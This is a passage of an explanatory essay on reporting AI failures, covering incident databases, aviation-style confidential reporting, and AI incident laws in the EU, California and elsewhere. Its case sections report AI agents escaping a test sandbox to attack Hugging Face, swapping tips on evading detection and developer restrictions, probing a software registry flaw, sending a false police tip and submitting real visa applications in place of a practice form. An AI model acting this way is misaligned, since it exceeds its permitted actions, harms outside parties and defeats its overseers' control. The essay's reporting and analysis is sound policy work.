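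The database may now depend less on journalists. Its editors now prefer primary documents, such as court filings and company disclosures. They can also use a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Four of the five newest entries on the front page in mid-November came from notices by organisations involved in the events. In one, the research organisation Epoch AI described how AI agents in another firm's safety tests had tried to exploit its website.

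A wiki moderator could do the same by publishing an account on the wiki and submitting the link. But Epoch AI had staff to write up the incident and knew what had happened, whereas the moderator of DseWiki probably didn't know. Someone who sees a failure in a private chat may also not want to publish the conversation.

### Which incidents draw a response

Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong and supply the technical detail that news articles lack. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports about 48 incidents. Only five were official, proactive responses from a developer or a deployer (the organisation using the system). None seemed to have come to the database directly from a company, and even the five contained almost nothing about what the company would do differently.

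Most of the other tagged reports were quotes that journalists had obtained from companies, or reactions from people such as parents and lawmakers. This helps explain why incidents with no known developer or deployer drew more responses than expected. They made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Most involved deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). After fake nude images of pupils reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school, one of the girls and her mother lobbied in Washington, and the state committed to drafting a new law.

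Responses seemed less common when the same organisation had built and deployed the system. Such cases made up 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with a response, though with only 48 incidents the difference could be chance. Richards and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organisation. Companies also engaged more when a regulator had power over the kind of harm involved.

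There were no tagged responses in cases where a business had built its product on a large company's language model. Mira's pet-care app would be one of these cases. An entry in the database might warn other cat owners, but she shouldn't expect it alone to bring a reply from the model's developer.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, but it lacks aviation's specialist teams, which investigate accidents and publish their findings. Aviation also has a separate channel for events that don't become accidents, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report mistakes and hazards in confidence.

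The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. The FAA therefore had NASA run the reporting system. Wei and Heim cite this as one reason people trust the system, because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can keep a reporter's identity from the FAA. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

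Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 300 feet too high, but no other aircraft is near. The pilot reports the error to NASA. NASA's analysts can call with questions, which they couldn't do if the report were anonymous. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date. If the FAA later learns of the error from another source, the pilot can use that receipt to avoid a fine or suspension.

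This protection applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can put the violation on record. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The system received more than two million reports between its creation in 1975 and 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim conclude that it has helped aviation learn, since it regularly produces hazard warnings and has revealed information that no other source had. It is much harder to establish how many accidents it has prevented, because better aircraft, training and accident investigation also made flying safer, and there is no comparable national aviation system without confidential reports to compare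 it with.

NASA also runs a version for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Workers can use it only if their employer takes part. Having an independent body receive reports is evidently not enough if the organisations that could punish reporters stay out.

The aviation system's main strength is that it covers near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that records only serious harm therefore gives people far fewer cases to learn from. If a coding agent tries to delete a project's release files and an approval step blocks the attempt, the event might not qualify as near harm in the AI Incident Database. An aviation-style system would cover it, so people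 could learn how the agent came so close to deleting the files.

### Why a pilot has a reason to file

Filing a report can protect a pilot from punishment. To use invented figures, if a pilot sees a 2% chance of a suspension that would cost $15,000 in pay, filing is worth $300 on average and takes perhaps half an hour. The FAA protects only people who file for themselves, so a pilot can't rely on a colleague's report. This largely removes the volunteer's dilemma, because both pilots in a cockpit have a reason to report however many others saw the error.

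A forum member who sees a chatbot fail usually faces no penalty that reporting would help them avoid, and they would benefit just as much if someone else reported it. Copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for forum users would give them confidentiality, which most of them don't need, without the incentive that leads pilots to file reports.

Like the pilot, some people who could report AI failures have made a mistake or broken a rule themselves. An engineer may have given an agent too much access, or a user may have broken a chatbot's terms of service while trying to reproduce a dangerous answer. A developer could promise not to suspend the account of anyone who reports such a test within ten days. Users would then have a reason to report the test themselves, because they couldn't get this protection by waiting for someone else to report. The promise would need limits like the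 FAA's, or people could use it as cover for deliberate misuse.

### Learning and accountability

Incident reporting can help prevent future failures or hold someone responsible for past ones. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that few systems do both, because the two goals often require opposite choices. For example, a company is less likely to volunteer an honest account of its mistake to a body that can fine it. The table adapts their comparison.

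| Choice | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A body that can't punish | A regulator |
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Identities | Hidden from regulators and the public | Known to the regulator |
| Use in legal proceedings | Restricted | Allowed |
| Events covered | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |

Fear of legal consequences affects individuals as well as companies. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but this result fits the design of ASRS.

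McGregor blames the same fear for AI companies' failure to share incident data, which the database's founders had expected them to do. In a lawsuit, an injured person's lawyer would look for a detailed account of how the product hurt them. McGregor advises having company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would also leave an injured user with less evidence and other developers with nothing to learn from. Wei and Heim propose building separate systems for the two goals, so that one record doesn't have to serve both.

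The conflict is weaker for members of open communities because they are usually reporting someone else's failure. The risk of a fine for OpenAI wouldn't have stopped the moderator of DseWiki from writing a report. A database can therefore publish an observer's account and name the company, while a separate, protected channel lets the company explain what went wrong. For DseWiki, the public record would have described the edits, and engineers could have explained confidentially why the agents made them.

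### A database for open communities

A database is useful to a forum or wiki only if it accepts reports of failures that no journalist has covered yet. The first form could ask only what happened, which product was involved and how to contact the person reporting, with a space for a link or screenshot. Staff could ask for the model's version and settings later if the case seemed worth pursuing. The database would mark each report as unconfirmed until someone had checked it. It should also accept reports from people who aren't sure that AI was involved.

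This would attract many poor reports. If 200 arrived each day and each took ten minutes to sort, sorting them would take about 33 hours a day, which is more than four people could do full-time. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added fewer than two incidents a day over the summer of 2026. Software would have to do some of the sorting, and somebody would have to pay people to do the rest.

Matching duplicate reports would save some of that time and might help people recognise what they had seen. The DseWiki agents left traces on three other sites. If the operators of those sites had reported the strange pages, they could have learned from a match that the pages were more than ordinary spam, months before the researchers found the wiki.

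The OECD's entries suggest that software shouldn't make the final decision on a match. A missed match wastes a few minutes of an editor's time, but a false one can hide a new failure behind an old record and lead observers to think they have nothing to add. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to treat similar names of people and companies only as candidates for a merge, and editors should treat similar events the same way. People should still be able to add examples after a match is confirmed.

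Each reporter should get an immediate receipt and, later, a short message saying what happened to the report. "We matched this with 14 other reports and sent it to the developer on Tuesday" would be enough. People who heard nothing would conclude that reporting is pointless, as some railway companies seem to have concluded about their own reporting system.

The database also needs a named contact at each large developer and at the sites that host open-weight models. Its staff should send confirmed reports directly to these contacts, since companies have shown little sign of responding to public entries. The public record could show the date of each message and whether anyone answered. Publishing this might embarrass some companies into replying, but Richards and colleagues' findings suggest that publicity often isn't enough when the people harmed are ordinary users. Staff should also send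 reports of serious failures to an authority that can demand an answer, where one exists.

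## Mandatory reporting

Reporting to bug bounties and incident databases is voluntary. A legal duty to report adds a penalty for staying silent, but only for those the law covers. The AI reporting laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois cover companies that develop AI, and one of them also covers organisations that use it for sensitive purposes. A forum member or wiki moderator who sees a failure can still ignore it without penalty.

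A reporting duty on companies could still help these observers. It could reveal failures that each outsider saw only in part, and it could require companies to deal with outsiders' reports.

### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". It defines these as malfunctions or other incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

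Article 55 of the act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

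Article 73 covers companies that supply AI for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this reporting duty partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations that use high-risk systems will then have to report any serious incident to the supplier immediately and to the authorities afterwards (Hennis, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, 2026).

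California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a different term, "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

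A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies can afford.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

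| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by each member state |
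| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Nobody by law | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | None |

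The size of the penalty affects whether a company has reason to comply. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million during negotiations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a company thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering an incident it hides, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. A company with $20 billion in revenue might accept that cost to avoid a week of bad press. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of $600 million, for an expected cost of $60 million with the same chance of being caught.

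### California's channel for the public

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. It is one of the few AI laws that give outside observers an official body to report to.

The channel suits few of the failures that open communities see. A report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a person looking at strange pages on a wiki can't know whether a model has deceived its developer. The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public.

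Observers also can't use the channel to learn what others have seen. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the office publishes only an anonymised annual summary (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also makes it easier for each observer to assume that somebody else has reported a failure.

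### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a security test, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. It got online through a previously unknown security flaw and attacked Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Hugging Face detected the attack and could tell that an autonomous agent was behind it, but not which model. It published an account of the attack about a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

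California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was killed or injured, and lawmakers had limited some categories of incident to cases with actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, traces these changes to lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI had asked the state in August to amend the law and "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state's Attorney General could investigate without a report only because the breach was already public. He opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

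OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though commentators disagree about whether it had to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that it did. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably led to none of the four results in the definition, and that the Commission's guidance, which does count cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the code of practice's five-day deadline, if it applied, because the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived.

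The AI Office then judged the documents it had received from OpenAI, and from Anthropic about a similar case, to be insufficient, and demanded more information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). No incident database can do this. A Commission spokesman had already warned that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

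### The wiki under the same rules

The DseWiki case almost certainly fell outside the EU definition. Of the four results, Hennis finds that only harm to property is even arguable. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents didn't have to break in, and the moderator could delete what they wrote. Even if the clean-up had taken 100 hours at €50 an hour, the damage would have come to €5,000, which few authorities would call serious.

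OpenAI filed no EU report about the wiki or about RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw on RubyGems, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret the reporting duty narrowly, because it reported only the most serious of its known incidents.

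Mission Local, which published Pho's article, points out that California's law didn't cover the wiki either. The fourth category comes closest to applying, because the agents shared advice on avoiding detection. But the state would also have needed evidence that this behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the agents were looking up public statistics.

A lower threshold would have helped other sites more than it would have helped the moderator. The deadlines in these laws run from the day a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI's staff discovered the agents on June 21, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 24, after the editing had stopped. An authority would still have known 72 days before the public did and could have warned the operators of other affected sites.

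A deadline that runs from discovery can start months after the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who apparently didn't know that an AI had written it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Such a deadline could have shortened only the time between detecting the false tip and telling the police.

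### The federal process

Federal guidance from October 2026 uses a definition that fits the wiki better. The guidance followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one.

According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process. The next day, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

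The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a stranger tricks an agent with a prompt injection, the result generally doesn't count, because someone was trying to make the system misbehave. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

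Agents that trade tips on evading their developer's restrictions would probably meet this definition, whether or not they caused any damage. But the guidance is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events.

### OpenAI's own framework

On September 16, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident, OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, as it had promised after the story broke. The framework explains which examples the company will report, how disclosure works and what each report will contain. OpenAI also published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in the previous six months.

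This fills the gap that OpenAI had blamed for its silence, at least for failures that its own staff find, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a right to a report. Fischer and Presta describe how uneven voluntary disclosure has been. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, did so by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

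### Kara's proposals and the objections

Existing rules brought few of these incidents to light. Zaheed Kara makes this point in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026. The public learned of them from independent researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and developers' own announcements. Kara recommends that reporting laws should:

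- include near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test a safe harbor for candid, early reports;
- make developers plan and carry out fixes, and spread the lessons across the industry.

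With the first two, the law would probably have covered both of the summer's cases, since neither injured anyone and the Hugging Face breach began in a test. An independent investigation would also suit the breach, because OpenAI's voluntary one left important questions unanswered. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

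Near-miss reports could overwhelm the authority that receives them. If AI incidents resemble the hospital incidents that Wei and Heim cite, where fewer than 1% caused major harm, a law that covers everything would produce more than 100 reports for each case of major harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. The authority could ask for serious incidents within days and near misses in a monthly batch with a few fixed fields. Analysts could then look for patterns in the batch and request details only about the cases that stand out.

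Liability, which McGregor blames for companies' silence, is harder to deal with. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbor could protect only the company's written analysis and leave the underlying logs available to the courts, so that injured people still have evidence.

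A duty to report can also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. In an invented example, careful monitoring would reveal 20 reportable incidents a year, and each report costs the company $200,000 in legal work and bad publicity, or $4 million in total. If the company doesn't monitor, outsiders expose one of the 20, at a cost of $1 million. Not monitoring therefore saves $3 million, before counting the value of what the company would have learned from the other 19. A safe harbor would have to cut the cost of a report below $50,000 to make monitoring cheaper. Rules on preserving data can also weaken the incentive not to monitor, because an inspector can search logs that the company never read.

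The burden on small developers is a weaker objection to the current American laws, because SB 53's penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But this threshold also exempts the small company behind Mira's pet-care app and the volunteer who fine-tuned its model. Matias and Zhang want New York to close this gap.

### What older duties have produced

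American regulators have had a similar rule for cars since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. In roughly the first ten months, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against concluding that Teslas were more dangerous. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so Tesla was better able to detect the crashes it had to report.

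Developers of open-weight models, like carmakers whose cars send no data back, don't automatically learn about failures. A law requiring them to report every serious incident may produce few reports unless the people who run the models have an easy way to tell them about incidents.

Companies that know about an incident don't always report it fully or on time. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late, which Tesla attributed to a problem with its data collection. In both cases, regulators could act because they had other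 evidence to compare with the filings. An AI authority would also need such evidence, and reports from outside observers could provide some of it.

The law could place the duty to report on observers themselves. Doctors offer the closest comparison, because they see harm from products they didn't make. Swedish doctors had a legal duty to report serious drug side effects when Bäckström and two colleagues (2004) searched patients' records for cases. Doctors had failed to report 86% of them, almost the same as the median of 85% for serious reactions in Hazell and Shakir's international review. One study of selected diagnoses can't show that the duty had no effect, but most cases clearly went unreported despite it. The authorities had no practical way to find out which side effects each doctor had seen, and they would know even less about what people on a public forum had seen.

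The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is too new to judge by its results. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Anyone else may report a vulnerability voluntarily to a national response team or the EU's cybersecurity agency. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to provide a contact point for outside reports and tell the maintainer when they find a flaw in a third-party component.

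### A duty to handle outsiders' reports

A similar rule for AI would solve much of Mira's problem. The maker of the pet-care app would have to give her somewhere to report the paracetamol answer and pass her report to the model's supplier, with the model's name and settings. She wouldn't need to find out which model had failed.

Parts of this duty already exist. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, sites that host other people's content must let anyone notify them of illegal material, confirm that they received the notice and tell the sender what they decided. Under the AI Act's code of practice, developers should look for serious incidents in social media posts and incident databases, and inform users and other outsiders of any direct reporting channels. But the code covers only serious incidents, so a developer could follow it and still reject a report of invented citations. CSET proposes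 adding a reporting system open to the whole public, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting by companies.

The law could also start the reporting period when a developer receives an outsider's report. American makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days of learning about them from any source, including a patient's complaint. If AI laws treated a credible outside report the same way, a developer couldn't delay its deadline by ignoring messages. In the wiki case, if the law covered such an incident, a message from the moderator on June 2 would have started the reporting period 19 days before OpenAI's staff visited the site.

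People also have more reason to report a failure if they expect an answer. In the earlier example of a developer who fixed only one reported failure in four, a large crowd stayed silent 80% of the time. If a duty to investigate and reply led the developer to fix half of the reported failures, the crowd would stay silent 40% of the time. A duty to reply wouldn't require a company to fix anything, however, and the company could comply by sending everyone the same polite message. An authority could discourage this by requiring companies to publish how many reports they confirmed, rejected and passed on, and by checking a random sample of the rejections.

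Large companies could handle the work of sorting reports. If a chatbot has a billion users and one in 10,000 sends a report each year, the developer receives 100,000 reports. At ten minutes each, sorting them takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. A volunteer who shares a fine-tuned model can't do that much work and might take the model down instead. Volunteers could be required only to name the original model and a contact address, and the hosting site could forward reports.

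None of this helps an observer who mistakes an AI agent's work for spam. Kara's attribution proposal would help more in that case. If agents had to carry an identifier that anyone could verify, the moderator of DseWiki could have checked whether the posts signed with OpenAI's name came from OpenAI, and would have known whom to contact.

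## Designated reporters

A community can make someone responsible for reporting without a law by appointing a designated reporter, a named person or body whose task is to report the failures its members see. If everyone knows that reporting is Ana's job, nobody has to guess who will act, and the group can settle into the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma in which she always reports.

A designated reporter can't report failures they never hear about. If the reporter reads one thread in ten on a busy forum, and the other members stop reporting because someone else has the job, about 90% of failures go unreported. Members therefore need a quick way to tell the reporter what they have seen.

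Telling Ana about a flaw can take much less effort than writing a report. In the earlier example, a fix would save each of 10,000 users 5 minutes, but a report takes 20 minutes to write, so nobody writes one. Suppose that tagging Ana in a thread takes one minute. Tagging is then a volunteer's dilemma with a *c*/*b* of 0.2, and somebody tags her about 80% of the time. If she follows up on only 85% of tagged failures, a tag is worth slightly less to each user, so users are slightly less likely to tag her, and the developer learns of the flaw about 65% of the time.

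Ana still loses more time on the report than the fix saves her, so someone may have to pay her.

Members also have to know who the designated reporter is. If only the moderators know about the appointment, a newcomer who sees a strange answer still won't know whom to tell.

### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents have tested what happens when one member of a group is responsible for safety. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained to behave well individually could still behave badly as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens and how to prevent it.

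In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, and treating 27 and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient. In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles, and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

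Either a single agent or a team of nine did the work. In the basic team, a manager divided the job among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The researchers compared five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

On the sepsis task, the teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap, at 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

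The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the basic team, estimated across all five models. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, points gained | News, points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
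| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead raised the score on the sepsis task by 79 points for Mythos Preview and 16 for Sonnet 4.6, but had no effect for Opus 4.1. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks. The group chat helped only some models. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

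Two of the arrangements that failed on the sepsis task are especially relevant to open communities. One made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. The other required coders to take any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This second arrangement is similar to naming a contact and waiting for messages, so a designated reporter may need to look for failures as well as receive reports of them.

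To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested and noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all the models, these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task and 76% of the gain from a safety lead. On the news task, they account for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers could assign the arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so these percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

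In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. An AI model gave Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead higher ethics scores than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

A forum differs from these teams in three important ways. The agents may have ignored problems outside their own part of the program because they were trained to follow instructions closely, whereas forum members have no assigned parts. The safety lead could repair the program, but Ana can only write to the developer. Unlike the agents, she also has to do the job unpaid after work. A little evidence suggests that responsibility makes people check more carefully. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research in which people relied less blindly on automated advice when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall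 performance.

### Making everyone responsible

All American states require professionals who work with children, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. By 2015, 18 states and Puerto Rico required every adult to do so, a policy called universal mandated reporting.

Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, compared 15 jurisdictions that had universal mandatory reporting in 2013 with 30 that didn't. They used records of 204,414 children reported as possible victims of physical abuse. Neither the rate of reports nor the rate of confirmed reports differed detectably between the two groups.

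Relatives, neighbours and other nonprofessionals sent 20% of reports where the law required everyone to report, compared with 14% elsewhere. But investigators confirmed a smaller share of their reports there. After adjusting for characteristics of the children and their carers, Ho and colleagues estimated that a nonprofessional's report had a one in eight chance of being confirmed where reporting was voluntary, and less than one in 15 where it was compulsory.

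Mental health and social service workers sent a smaller share of the reports in states where everyone has a duty to report. Ho and colleagues suggest that some of these workers may have assumed that others would report (diffusion of responsibility). Or families and neighbours may have reported problems before these professionals saw them. The extra reports from nonprofessionals would also shrink every profession's share, but not by enough to explain the difference. They would have lowered mental health workers' share from 8.4% to about 7.9%, but the actual share was 5.3%.

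It is hard to tell whether the laws caused any of this, because the study covers one year and states didn't adopt their laws at random. States also differ in how they define and confirm abuse, and investigators confirmed 1.4% of reports in Wyoming but 54% in South Carolina. The analysis of individual reports didn't account for how they were grouped by state, so its results look more certain than they are. The comparison of overall rates included only 45 jurisdictions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

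Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence. A study cited by Ho and colleagues found that, between 2000 and 2010, reports of physical abuse rose under universal reporting duties but the rate of confirmed victims didn't. In 2014, Pennsylvania instead added more professions to its list of mandated reporters, broadened its definition of abuse and raised the penalties for failing to report. Unfounded reports overwhelmed child protection agencies, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. The state made these changes together after a notorious abuse case, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

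Training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) used 2019 data to examine universal duties, training requirements and anonymous reporting by mandated reporters. It found no overall relationship between these policies and the chance that investigators would confirm a report.

Professionals had to report in every state, so these studies show what happened where states extended the duty to everyone else. None of them compares a designated reporter with a universal duty. The earlier laws covering professionals coincided with more confirmed reports and fewer child deaths, though much else changed over those decades. The main lesson for an open community is that requiring every member to report could produce many weak reports that somebody has to sort.

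### Contacts, rotas and drug safety officers

Open-source projects and drug companies already give people roles like Ana's. Many projects name a security contact, who receives private reports of vulnerabilities and finds a developer to fix them. Larger projects share the work. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, engineers take turns sorting new security reports, so each report has an owner but no one person is permanently responsible.

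Drug companies have a more formal role. The European Union requires each company that sells a medicine there to have a named person responsible for its safety monitoring system. The authorities know who this person is, and the company must arrange cover for absences. Companies must report serious suspected side effects to the authorities within 15 days. So if a doctor tells a company that a patient collapsed after taking its drug, somebody has a legal duty to make sure the report reaches the authorities.

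A designated reporter makes it easier for people to know whom to tell and harder for a report to get lost, but it is less clear that the role leads more people to report. A drug safety officer can pass on only what doctors and patients tell the company, and most side effects go unreported even though doctors have somewhere to report them. A named contact may help more with AI failures, because many AI companies have no reporting channel.

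### Swarmchasers

The researchers who exposed the DseWiki case were not designated reporters. They published the data they found, and Willison turned it into a database that anyone could explore.

Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the original report hadn't mentioned. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents on the wiki used. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By September 10, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios.

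Most of these finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell which company was running them.

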